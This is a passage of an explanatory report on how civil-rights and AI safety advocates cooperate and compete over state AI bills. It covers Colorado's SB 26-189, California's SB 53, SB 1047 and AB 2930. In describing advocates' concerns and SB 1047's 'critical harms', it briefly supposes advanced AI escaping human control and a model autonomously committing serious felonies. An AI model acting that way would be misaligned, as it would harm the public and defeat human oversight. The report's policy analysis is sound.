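# Cooperation and rivalry between civil-rights and AI safety advocates in US state legislatures

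## The two groups of advocates and the two kinds of state AI bill

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the American debate over regulating it has moved to state legislatures. Two groups of advocates press their case there. Civil-rights advocates fight discrimination and other harms that AI systems already cause. The term covers algorithmic-justice groups, which oppose unfair decisions by software, and disability, labour and consumer groups when they act on such harms. AI safety advocates worry chiefly about catastrophes caused by mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks, or advanced systems that escape human control.

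Each group has its own kind of bill. An algorithmic-discrimination bill puts duties on those who make or use automated systems for important decisions about people, to prevent or expose unfair treatment. A frontier bill puts duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to prevent or disclose catastrophic risks. Colorado enacted an algorithmic-discrimination law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026. Illinois became the third state with a frontier law, after California and New York, when its governor signed one in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). People disagree about whether the two groups help or hinder each other.

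### Who the advocates are

TechEquity campaigns in California. In the California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *Legislation to be Introduced to Protect Californians from AI-Driven Discrimination* (2025), its founder, Catherine Bracy, says that algorithms help to decide who gets benefits, housing and health care, and that people can suffer discrimination "without them even knowing about it". She wants people to be able to see how such tools work and to change wrong decisions.

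The Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which works nationally, was launched in September 2023 by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its education fund. In the Center's collection *Our Tech, Our Future*, by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, explains the mechanism that most worries civil-rights advocates. Hiring software makes predictions from historical data, so it can repeat and amplify past employers' discrimination against women, people of colour, older workers and people with disabilities. Burrows wants employers to test a tool on their own data before adopting it and to monitor its effects afterwards. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, is more a research body than a lobby group. Its concerns extend beyond hiring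 and housing, and it wants the companies that build generative AI to be held accountable for exploited labour and for their products' output.

Among AI safety advocates, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it aims to keep American leadership in AI while guarding against "AI-related national security threats". Its priorities include malicious use of AI and the security of computing power. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, wants to steer technology "away from extreme large-scale risks". It advises policymakers on what AI might add to biological, nuclear and cyber threats, and promotes state and federal legislation. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, which became California's frontier AI law in 2025. Its co-founder Thomas Woodside said in a statement published by the youth-led group Encode that the bill would give "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their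 AI systems secure". All three organisations focus first on the companies that build the most powerful models and give little attention to the employers and landlords who buy software.

The two groups overlap more than these profiles suggest, and lately it is AI safety advocates who have taken up the other group's concerns. In *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026), the Future of Life Institute announced spending in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and spoke of residents' privacy, jobs and health care as well as their safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, started a fifty-state programme in September 2026 that covers both frontier risks and threats to workers and families, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026). Naming a concern in a campaign takes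 less commitment, though, than lobbying for another group's bill on hiring software.

### The quarrel of 2023

The dispute between the two groups is older than the bills. On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous's *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". More than 2,000 people signed it within days, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted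 more than 350 signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The pause letter had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, replied on March 31 in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, from the exploitation of workers to the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four co-authors, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is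 a privilege that some of us don't have". These objections already contain the diversion claim, which is that work on catastrophic AI risk takes attention, money or legislative effort away from present harms. In 2023 the claim was made about an open letter, and whether it holds for legislation is a separate question.

### An employer and a developer

Suppose an employer in Colorado uses software to rank job applicants. Under the state's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the employer is a "deployer" and the firm that sold the software is a "developer". The law applies when the software's output materially influences a consequential decision, meaning one that affects a person's access to work, housing, credit, education, health care or similar necessities. It covers tools that rank or score applicants, but not tools that only summarise applications for a human reader without giving a score or recommendation.

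From January 1, 2027, the vendor must give the employer documentation of the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data behind it. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has thirty days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant may then correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general enforces these rules. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), applicants gain no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must first give a company sixty days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

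None of these duties requires anyone to test the ranking for bias, but other bills of this kind do. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, AB 1018 would make developers evaluate how their systems perform and identify potential disparate impacts (unequal effects on different groups of people). TechEquity's advocacy arm sponsors the bill with the service workers' union SEIU California. A documented check of a system's purpose, data and likely effects, including discrimination, is commonly called an impact assessment. Much of the fighting over algorithmic-discrimination bills is about whether to require one.

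Suppose a company has trained a new general-purpose model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 applies to the company if the training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and it reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). These larger developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide which capabilities are dangerous, how they assess them and what they do about them. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts as a catastrophic risk under the law if it could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law excludes information that anyone could find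 elsewhere in much the same form.

When the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. SB 53 sets no standard that the model must meet, and a worrying result does not by itself bar release. The committee's staff called it "a very light-touch approach". A large developer that departs from its own framework or fails to report a critical safety incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

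| | Employer screening applicants (Colorado, SB 26-189) | Developer testing a model for help with weapons (California, SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated party | The employer that uses the software and the firm that supplies it | The company that trains a frontier model, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year |
| Trigger | Output that materially influences a consequential decision about a person | Training that takes more than 10^26 operations |
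| Duty | Documentation, notice, explanation, correction of data, human review | Published framework, summary of risk assessments, incident reports |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |

The two kinds of law differ most in what triggers them. Colorado's applies when somebody uses a system on a person, while California's applies when somebody builds a system of a certain size, before it has hurt anyone. Kohler (2024) made the same distinction in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, writing that other state efforts dealt with harmful outputs such as discrimination, while SB 1047, the frontier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with the development process. The two kinds of law therefore seldom bind the same company for the same act. Colorado's even exempts general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets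 them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. Legislators and advocates can support both kinds of bill without contradiction. If the bills compete, it is more likely to be for hearing time, staff and political goodwill than over what the law should contain.

### How a group takes a position

Sponsoring a bill is the biggest commitment a group can make. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes a bill together with the legislator who wrote it. (In Colorado, the word means the legislator.) Shaudi Falamaki Fulp, a former Capitol lobbyist, told the public broadcaster KQED that sponsoring can involve drafting the text, writing the talking points and lobbying for votes.

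Outside sponsorship is also common. Kroeger's *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) found that 40% of the bills introduced in California between 1993 and 2014 listed an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of those that became law. In the study's supporting information, bills with a sponsor from outside government passed roughly 20 percentage points more often than comparable bills with none. Some of that gap may exist because groups pick bills likely to pass anyway. No law requires legislators to name their sponsors, but the custom is strong enough that one bill analysis names the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds as a sponsor.

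Testifying requires less of a group but lets it say very little. At a hearing transcribed by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, Senator Thomas Umberg allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position.

Most groups write letters instead. Committee staff list the senders in the bill analysis, the briefing they prepare for legislators before a hearing, and a group's entry in that list is its registered position. A group can also use its letter to bargain. If it takes a "support if amended" position, it withholds support until the bill's author makes named changes. If it takes an "oppose unless amended" position, it offers to drop its opposition in return for such changes. A group can also choose not to get involved in a bill at all.

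### Reading the lists, and the gaps in them

The lists of supporters and opponents in bill analyses are the best public evidence of who backed what in California, but they are incomplete. Staff of the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee count "oppose unless amended" as opposition but do not list "support if amended", according to the *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026). A disability-rights group that likes half of a frontier bill and wants the other half rewritten will therefore be listed as an opponent or left out, depending on which phrase its letter uses. The California Senate Human Services Committee notes neither kind of conditional letter, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's analyses list no supporters or opponents. A group may thus appear in one committee's analysis and be missing from the next,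 even though its opinion of the bill has not changed.

Committee lists of supporters can also be incomplete or out of date. The Senate privacy committee may omit letters that arrive late or that went only to another committee, and it carries an old position forward until the group sends a new one. Before SB 53's Assembly hearing on September 11, 2025, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed more than fifty supporters, but its staff cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Some of those names may therefore belong to groups that had endorsed a stronger bill. Counting the names is also unreliable, because Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice are listed separately but appear to be one organisation.

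Reading the letters would settle many of these doubts, but California does not post them online. CalMatters' *What are they trying to hide?* (2026) reported that two bills to publish them had stalled in the Assembly, although at least ten other state legislatures already post such letters. When the newsroom asked the Assembly for letters received up to February 10, they came in May, after many of the bills had died or been heavily amended. Outsiders must rely on brief testimony and staff analyses, and Jerry Hill, a former state senator, complained to CalMatters that some analyses took slanted positions.

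A group's silence on a bill is harder to interpret than a stated position. The group may stay off a list of supporters because it disagrees but would rather not say so in public, or because it lacks the staff. According to research reviewed in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024), citizen groups lobby less than businesses because they have little money and political expertise, and because many are public charities, whose tax status caps their spending on lobbying. (The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has a different tax status, without that cap.) A group may also be silent because it has other priorities. The Center for Civil Rights and Technology, for example, also works on voting, online platforms and broadband.

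Of the six organisations profiled above, the September list for SB 53 includes the Future of Life Institute, the Secure AI Project and TechEquity's advocacy arm. It does not include the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, DAIR or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Unless a group has said elsewhere that it disagrees, its absence is not evidence of disagreement, so the first two absences do not on their own show that civil-rights advocates were unenthusiastic about the bill. Nobody would conclude from the Action Fund's absence that it objects to laws against catastrophic risk.

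## California's SB 1047 in 2024: who backed it, who criticised it and who stayed out

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. It was the first frontier AI bill to reach a governor's desk, and so the first to give civil-rights advocates a strong reason to take sides, but few formally did. The National Organization for Women, several unions and a Latino foundation supported the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted nearly all of it deleted. Reactions from researchers who study discrimination ranged from qualified praise to impatience. The large national civil-rights organisations do not appear on the committee lists from that spring.

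### What the bill required

The bill dealt with models that nobody had yet built. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up in June covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Staff estimated in the committee's *SB 1047* (2024) that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of that computing power.

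Wiener wanted the bill to prevent "critical harms". Its examples included a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill also covered equally grave harm from a model that, acting on its own, did something that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it, and any other harms of similar severity. These examples did not include biased hiring or lending. The word "discrimination" occurs once in the staff's summary of the bill, in a rule about the prices that AI and cloud companies charge their customers.

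Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify which tests would show whether the model posed an unreasonable risk and when the developer would shut it down. After training, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially, a prohibition that SB 53 does not contain.

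The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Developers could not stop employees from telling the attorney general about violations or punish them for doing so. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and keep the records for seven years. The state would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups.

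The bill changed considerably in the legislature. The spring version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, and to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could rule them out was exempt from most of the other duties. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Assembly committee staff also found the timing confusing, but they abolished the exemption, which was not the remedy business wanted. Every covered model would then have to go through the whole procedure.

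The Assembly committee also required outside audits starting in 2028, whereas the earlier text had only a voluntary scheme for accrediting auditors. It limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's own control. Open-source programmers had feared that anyone who published a model would have to build a kill switch into every copy.

In August Wiener accepted further amendments, several of which the AI company Anthropic had requested. They removed a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the perjury provisions, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The final text also moved the audits up to 2026.

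Companies disliked the bill's liability provisions most. Under the June version, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits would be about $10 million and $30 million. Under the final bill, according to Context's *Battle rages over US's first binding AI safety bill in California*, the attorney general could sue a developer that lacked appropriate safeguards if its model caused a disaster.

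This lost the bill little support among legislators. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* shows that the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on May 21 and the Assembly's judiciary committee approved it by 9 to 1 on July 2. The Assembly's privacy committee had voted 8 to 0 in favour on June 18, with three Republicans not voting. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) lists the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, among the eight. She also wrote AB 2930, that year's algorithmic-discrimination bill, and her staff called the duties in SB 1047 "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" of the industry. The full Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day.

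### Where the sponsors came from

Three organisations sponsored SB 1047, and only the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had begun with a focus on catastrophic risk. Encode Justice, now called Encode, began with algorithmic justice. Sneha Revanur founded it as a teenager in 2020 to fight Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with assessments of how likely defendants were to miss court or commit another crime. Voters rejected the measure. Opponents of such assessments argue that they repeat the racial disparities in the arrest and conviction records they draw on, and civil-rights advocates fear that hiring software will repeat disparities in the same way.

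By 2024 Encode's concerns had widened. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, testified for SB 1047 on April 23, at a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). Gandhi called Encode a youth movement for "safe, equitable AI" with a thousand members, and said it had advised the White House on its AI Bill of Rights. Protection against algorithmic discrimination is one of that document's five principles. But the risks Gandhi named were biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so Encode argued for the bill on the same grounds as AI safety advocates.

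Economic Security California Action works on economic policy and belongs to the Economic Security Project, a national organisation known for promoting guaranteed incomes and for its work against monopolies. Its director, Teri Olle, told the senators she was there to discuss market concentration. She said that a handful of companies control the computing power AI research needs, and so they decide what researchers can build. Meta had announced plans to buy 350,000 specialised chips, while Stanford's main AI laboratory had 68. Olle supported the bill because it would create CalCompute and require cloud companies and developers to publish their prices, and she did not mention weapons or loss of control.

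The two sponsors with other origins thus made all the sponsors' arguments that day, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's lobbyist gave only a name and a position. It is hard to tell how much this arrangement swayed the senators. Republican senator Scott Wilk said that he had abstained in an earlier committee because much of the subject was over legislators' heads, but that he would now vote yes because he thought the technology potentially very dangerous and preferred to err on the side of safety. Olle's argument about chips does not seem to have been the deciding factor for him.

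CalCompute, however, gave people who cared little about catastrophes a reason to support at least part of the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed SB 1047, praised CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute supported the whole bill but worried about who would pay for the cluster. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, it warned that private donations would probably come from the companies the bill regulated, and asked the state to rely on public money where it could. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wanted to delete the rest of the bill, shared that worry.

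### The supporters in April, June and September

When the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 2, staff listed 41 supporters. Most were AI safety groups, research organisations, startups and investors, including Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute and an AI safety student team at Harvard. The committee's summary mentions support from "labor organizations", but the list contains only one, a district council of the Iron Workers, and no national civil-rights organisation. The nine opponents were all business associations.

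By June the list had 39 names, and the three new supporters differed in kind from the earlier ones. They were the service workers' union SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University. Five earlier supporters were no longer listed, including the Iron Workers, the Future of Life Institute and Imbue, a startup that, according to Wiener, the bill would have covered. The campaign for the bill still counted the Iron Workers and Imbue as supporters in September, so absence from the June list did not necessarily mean that a group had changed its mind.

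Most of the other labour and women's groups spoke up once the bill had reached the governor. In September, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, each wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to sign it, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). NOW is on neither the April nor the June list. It also joined youth groups and doctors at an online press conference that Wiener held that month, according to *In Dreamforce 'stunt,' Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*, a news story on NOW's website.

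| | Labour | Civil-rights, women's and community groups | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2, Senate Judiciary Committee | Iron Workers district council | None of national standing | 9 business associations |
| June 18, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | SEIU California | Latino Community Foundation; the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy would "support if amended" | 19 business groups, and 2 more that would "oppose unless amended" |
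| September, letters and press reports | SAG-AFTRA, Iron Workers, California Federation of Labor Unions | NOW, Fund Her, Latino Community Foundation | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress |

These groups gave reasons closer to those of AI safety advocates than one might expect. On its website, in *One of California's most influential unions weighs in on AI safety bill* (2024), NOW chose to quote a line from its letter about how California's safety standards "will change the world". That argument is about the state's influence, in which women would have no special stake. In an open letter reported by Deadline, 125 people from Hollywood, including Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal, told Newsom that the bill was about protecting everyone, not about protecting artists, and that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction.

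Performers' own grievances against AI were chiefly about digital copies of their voices and faces. SAG-AFTRA was supporting separate bills on those, which reached Newsom in the same weeks, so it could back SB 1047 without giving anything up. One coalition also combined the two kinds of demand, asking Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, a bill requiring developers to disclose what data they had trained their systems on. Gebru and her co-authors had called for laws of that sort in their reply to the pause letter of 2023.

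After the veto, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that more than 4,000 people had phoned the governor's office in September. It also reported that more than 7,000 had signed a petition from Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and that the number of artists had grown to over 180.

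This support was broad, but much of it came late. SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation joined while the Assembly could still amend the bill. The September letters arrived after the final votes, when Newsom could only sign the bill or veto it. A union or women's group that endorses a finished bill gives it credibility and takes some political risk, particularly in opposing Nancy Pelosi and much of the state's technology industry, but it has no say over the contents. The final list of harms does not cover the discrimination that NOW or the Latino Community Foundation might have raised if they had joined the drafting in February.

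### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco non-profit that defends civil liberties online, took an early and detailed position on the bill. Its letter of March 26, *S.B. 1047* (2024), is labelled "support if amended" and asks for the bill to be cut back to CalCompute. That would have meant Wiener giving up everything that made it a frontier bill, so the label alone makes EFF look more supportive than it was. EFF sent the letter to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee a week before the hearing, but it is on neither of that committee's lists. The Assembly committee, which prints conditional positions, listed EFF in June beside Oakland Privacy, a local group that opposes surveillance.

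Most of EFF's objections were to the drafting. The bill defined a safety incident partly as a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model, without explaining what that meant, and did not say who would decide which other threats were as severe as those it listed. EFF argued that vague rules favour the companies that can pay the most for lawyers. It also objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety predictions turned out wrong, and to the customer records required of cluster operators, because the attorney general could demand them. It feared government control over models that people were using lawfully.

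Wiener and the Assembly committee addressed some of these criticisms. At the April hearing, Wiener announced amendments that clarified what counted as a safety incident and how the state would treat good-faith errors. The phrase about a sustained sequence had been removed by June, and the perjury provisions were removed in August. Wiener responded to concerns about the cost of compliance by saying that the bill would bind only a "very small handful" of developers and give the great majority of startups no new duties. He told Context that the bill was "very flexible" rather than vague, so that safeguards could develop along with the industry. But in June the bill still contained the catch-all for other severe harms and the rule on customer records.

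EFF's deeper objection was that testing a model alone will not show whether it is safe if harm depends on what people do with its output. It borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Criminals can use a language model to write phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link. The email may be ordinary, asking the reader to look at a document before a deadline. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

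The example is a good one, but it applies less to SB 1047 than to a law against online fraud. Unlike a polite reminder about a deadline, expert instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in themselves. The June version of the bill also excluded harms from information already available to the public. EFF's argument is stronger for cyberattacks, since an attack on a power grid may consist of many small programming tasks that each look harmless. Wiener told senators that nobody can reduce risk to zero, but that a company whose tests showed that a model might shut down the grid should take steps to prevent it.

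### Critics who wanted something else first

Alongside its complaints about the bill's drafting, EFF argued that focusing on long-term catastrophes "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made a similar argument after the bill had passed. She told KQED that SB 1047 showed lawmakers were too concerned with existential risk and not concerned enough with preventing particular forms of discrimination. The bill had got "the most noise for God knows what reason", she said. She would have preferred lawmakers to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it has already led to racial discrimination, and to set standards for potentially discriminatory technology adopted by government contractors.

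Hanna criticised the legislature's priorities and said little about the bill's provisions, so no amendment on thresholds or audits would have satisfied her. EFF objected to the bill's drafting, and its objections would have applied even if California had already outlawed biased algorithms.

People with quite different aims made a similar criticism. In August eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the bill neglected imminent risks such as misinformation and discrimination. They also argued, much as Google had in July, that it would drive AI companies out of the state. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". Taken literally, that is an argument for laws on how employers, lenders and insurers use AI, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were lobbying against such a bill,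 AB 2930, in the same session. Claims by opponents of regulation that a frontier bill ignores discrimination are weak evidence of what civil-rights advocates think.

Wiener replied in an open letter in August that SB 1047 dealt with "severe and very tangible risks to national security and public safety". Gandhi had told senators in April that the risks were "real and urgent". These statements address people who think AI catastrophes are fanciful, but not Hanna, who could grant that the risks are real and still ask why they should come before the wrongful arrest of someone misidentified by facial recognition. The bill's text is a somewhat better reply to her, because it would have added duties without removing any that existed under other laws, leaving anti-discrimination law as it was. Later sections discuss whether the bill diverted effort from AB 2930.

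Other advocates for action on present harms were more favourable to the bill. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that supports AI regulation, told ABC News that it was "great to see the focus on addressing and mitigating harms" before products reach the market. Her praise is notable because civil-rights advocates also want hiring software checked before anyone uses it. But she said the bill left many current risks unaddressed, such as biased algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets health care. She thought the states had an important part to play with Congress "kind of stuck".

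Samantha Gordon, chief program officer at TechEquity, had lobbied for AB 2930, which Bauer-Kahan withdrew that August after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment. She had also helped organise a working group on AI with privacy, labour and human-rights organisations. Gordon had reason to resent the success of SB 1047, but she told KQED that its passage was important progress, along with the passage of SB 892, a bill on standards for the AI services that state agencies buy. She thought California's rules still had "gaping holes" and that the state needed laws on discrimination, disclosure and transparency, as well as on uses of AI that should be banned.

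Myers West and Gordon wanted more laws alongside SB 1047 rather than changes to the bill itself, so their remarks gave Wiener little to rebut. He had designed the bill to be narrow. He told the April hearing that he had decided against making companies get a government licence before releasing a model, though some people wanted him to. Gerard de Graaf, who directed the EU's office in San Francisco, saw the bills in a similar light to Gordon. He visited the legislators who wrote SB 1047, AB 2930 and a third bill, on labelling AI-generated content. He told CalMatters that the three together would accomplish most of what the EU's AI Act sets out to do.

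### Did any civil-rights group oppose it?

The April and June lists of registered opponents do not include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) or any other civil-rights organisation. The closest name on the June list is the Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses, a business group. Both lists predate the August amendments and the lobbying of the governor, so a civil-rights organisation may have sent a letter of opposition later in the summer. But Context's account of the opposition in September covers companies, investors and members of Congress, and the only feminist or civil-rights organisation it mentions is NOW, which supported the bill. The record suggests that civil-rights advocates who disliked the bill said so to journalists or asked for amendments, and that formal opposition came from business.

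More groups stayed out than took a side. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology is on neither the list of supporters nor the list of opponents. TechEquity isn't either, though its chief program officer welcomed the bill's passage within days of the session's end. In making the case for the bill, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted TechEquity's principles for AI policy before turning to existential risk. One of the principles they quoted is that developers and vendors must bear the burden of proving that their tools do no harm. TechEquity had written the principles with jobs, housing and health care in mind, but they work almost as well as an argument for testing frontier models before release.

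### The veto

In mid-September, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, Newsom expressed concern about the bill's "outsized" impact and said of AI, "I want to maintain our dominance". But he also spoke of a responsibility to address the more extreme concerns. He vetoed the bill on September 29.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models according to their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, helped to make critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but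 he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

Newsom's next steps suggest that the veto was not a victory for Hanna's or Myers West's view, although the complaint about critical decisions sounds like theirs. He convened a working group on frontier models rather than on automated decisions about jobs, homes and loans. Wiener's office later wrote on the California Senate's website that Newsom had asked the group for an "empirical, science-based" analysis of the models' capabilities and risks. Its leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had argued publicly that SB 1047 would harm the AI industry. The group's work led in 2025 to SB 53, another frontier bill.

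## California's bills on automated decisions, 2024 to 2026: did AI safety groups help?

In the session that produced SB 1047, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was trying to pass AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by software. She also chaired the Assembly committee that strengthened and advanced SB 1047. Three leading AI safety groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, registered support for SB 1047, but none of them is on the committee lists for AB 2930. One of SB 1047's sponsors is on those lists, but it is an economic-policy group. The known sponsors of California's later bills on automated decisions are unions and civil-rights advocates.

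### What AB 2930 would have meant for a landlord

AB 2930 was Bauer-Kahan's second attempt to regulate automated decisions. Her first, AB 331, died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in 2023, and the new version no longer let individuals sue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), the bill's provisions came from the White House's AI Bill of Rights, which Encode told senators it had advised on. To show the need for such rules, committee staff cited Amazon's experimental hiring software. Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and realised by 2015 that it was not rating men and women evenly.

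AB 2930 applied to any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, meaning it could change the outcome. It covered public agencies as well as businesses, and decisions about housing, jobs, education, financial services, government benefits and parts of the criminal justice system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes the June 24 version, which was close to the bill's strongest form.

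Suppose a property company with 60 employees buys software that scores rental applicants. Before selling it, the vendor must carry out an impact assessment, and repeat it every year. The vendor records what the tool is for, what information it uses, how the vendor checked that the scores are valid, and whether they might put people at a disadvantage because of race, disability or another protected trait. If the vendor finds that the tool rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants who have paid their rent equally reliably, it cannot sell the tool until it has dealt with that risk.

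Once the vendor has done so, it gives the landlord the results, along with the tool's known limitations. The landlord can rely on the vendor's assessment if it uses the tool as intended. If it alters the tool substantially, for instance by retraining it on its own past tenants, it has to do an assessment itself. (Firms with fewer than 55 employees are exempt unless their tools affect at least 1,000 people a year.)

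Before scoring anyone, the landlord must tell applicants about the tool, including which personal characteristics it measures and how they affect the decision. If the score alone decides who gets the flat, an applicant can ask for a different procedure, such as having a person read the file, and the landlord must agree if that is technically feasible. Rejected applicants must get a simple explanation of the main factors and a chance to correct mistakes, such as an eviction of somebody with the same name.

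The state's privacy agency can demand the assessment within 30 days and can fine the landlord or vendor up to $10,000 per violation. Public prosecutors and the state's Civil Rights Department can seek $25,000 for each violation that involves discrimination, but they must first give the company 45 days to fix it. The applicant cannot sue under the bill but keeps any rights she has under existing civil-rights law.

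Like SB 1047, the bill required companies to test their own products before release and barred release if the tests revealed a serious enough problem. An AI safety group that supported this approach for frontier models had no obvious reason in principle to oppose it for tenant screening, though it might well have thought the subject was outside its field.

### The bill's first supporters were companies

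At the bill's first hearing, on April 16, 2024, its three registered supporters were Microsoft, the business-software company Workday, and the advocacy group Secure Justice. Microsoft wrote that the bill matched its own framework for responsible AI, and that some organisations would never adopt good practices voluntarily. Workday called a "wait and see" approach unworkable. It also warned against trying to solve every AI problem in a single bill, saying that bills that broad tend to fail.

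Most of the groups one would expect to support a bill against discrimination were still negotiating changes to it. Fifteen worker, consumer and civil-rights organisations had written to Bauer-Kahan on April 3 that they would "support, if amended". Their letter, Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), included a marked-up bill and a reason for each change. The signatories included TechEquity Action, SEIU California, the California Nurses Association, Legal Aid at Work, the Greenlining Institute and Economic Security California Action, which was then sponsoring SB 1047.

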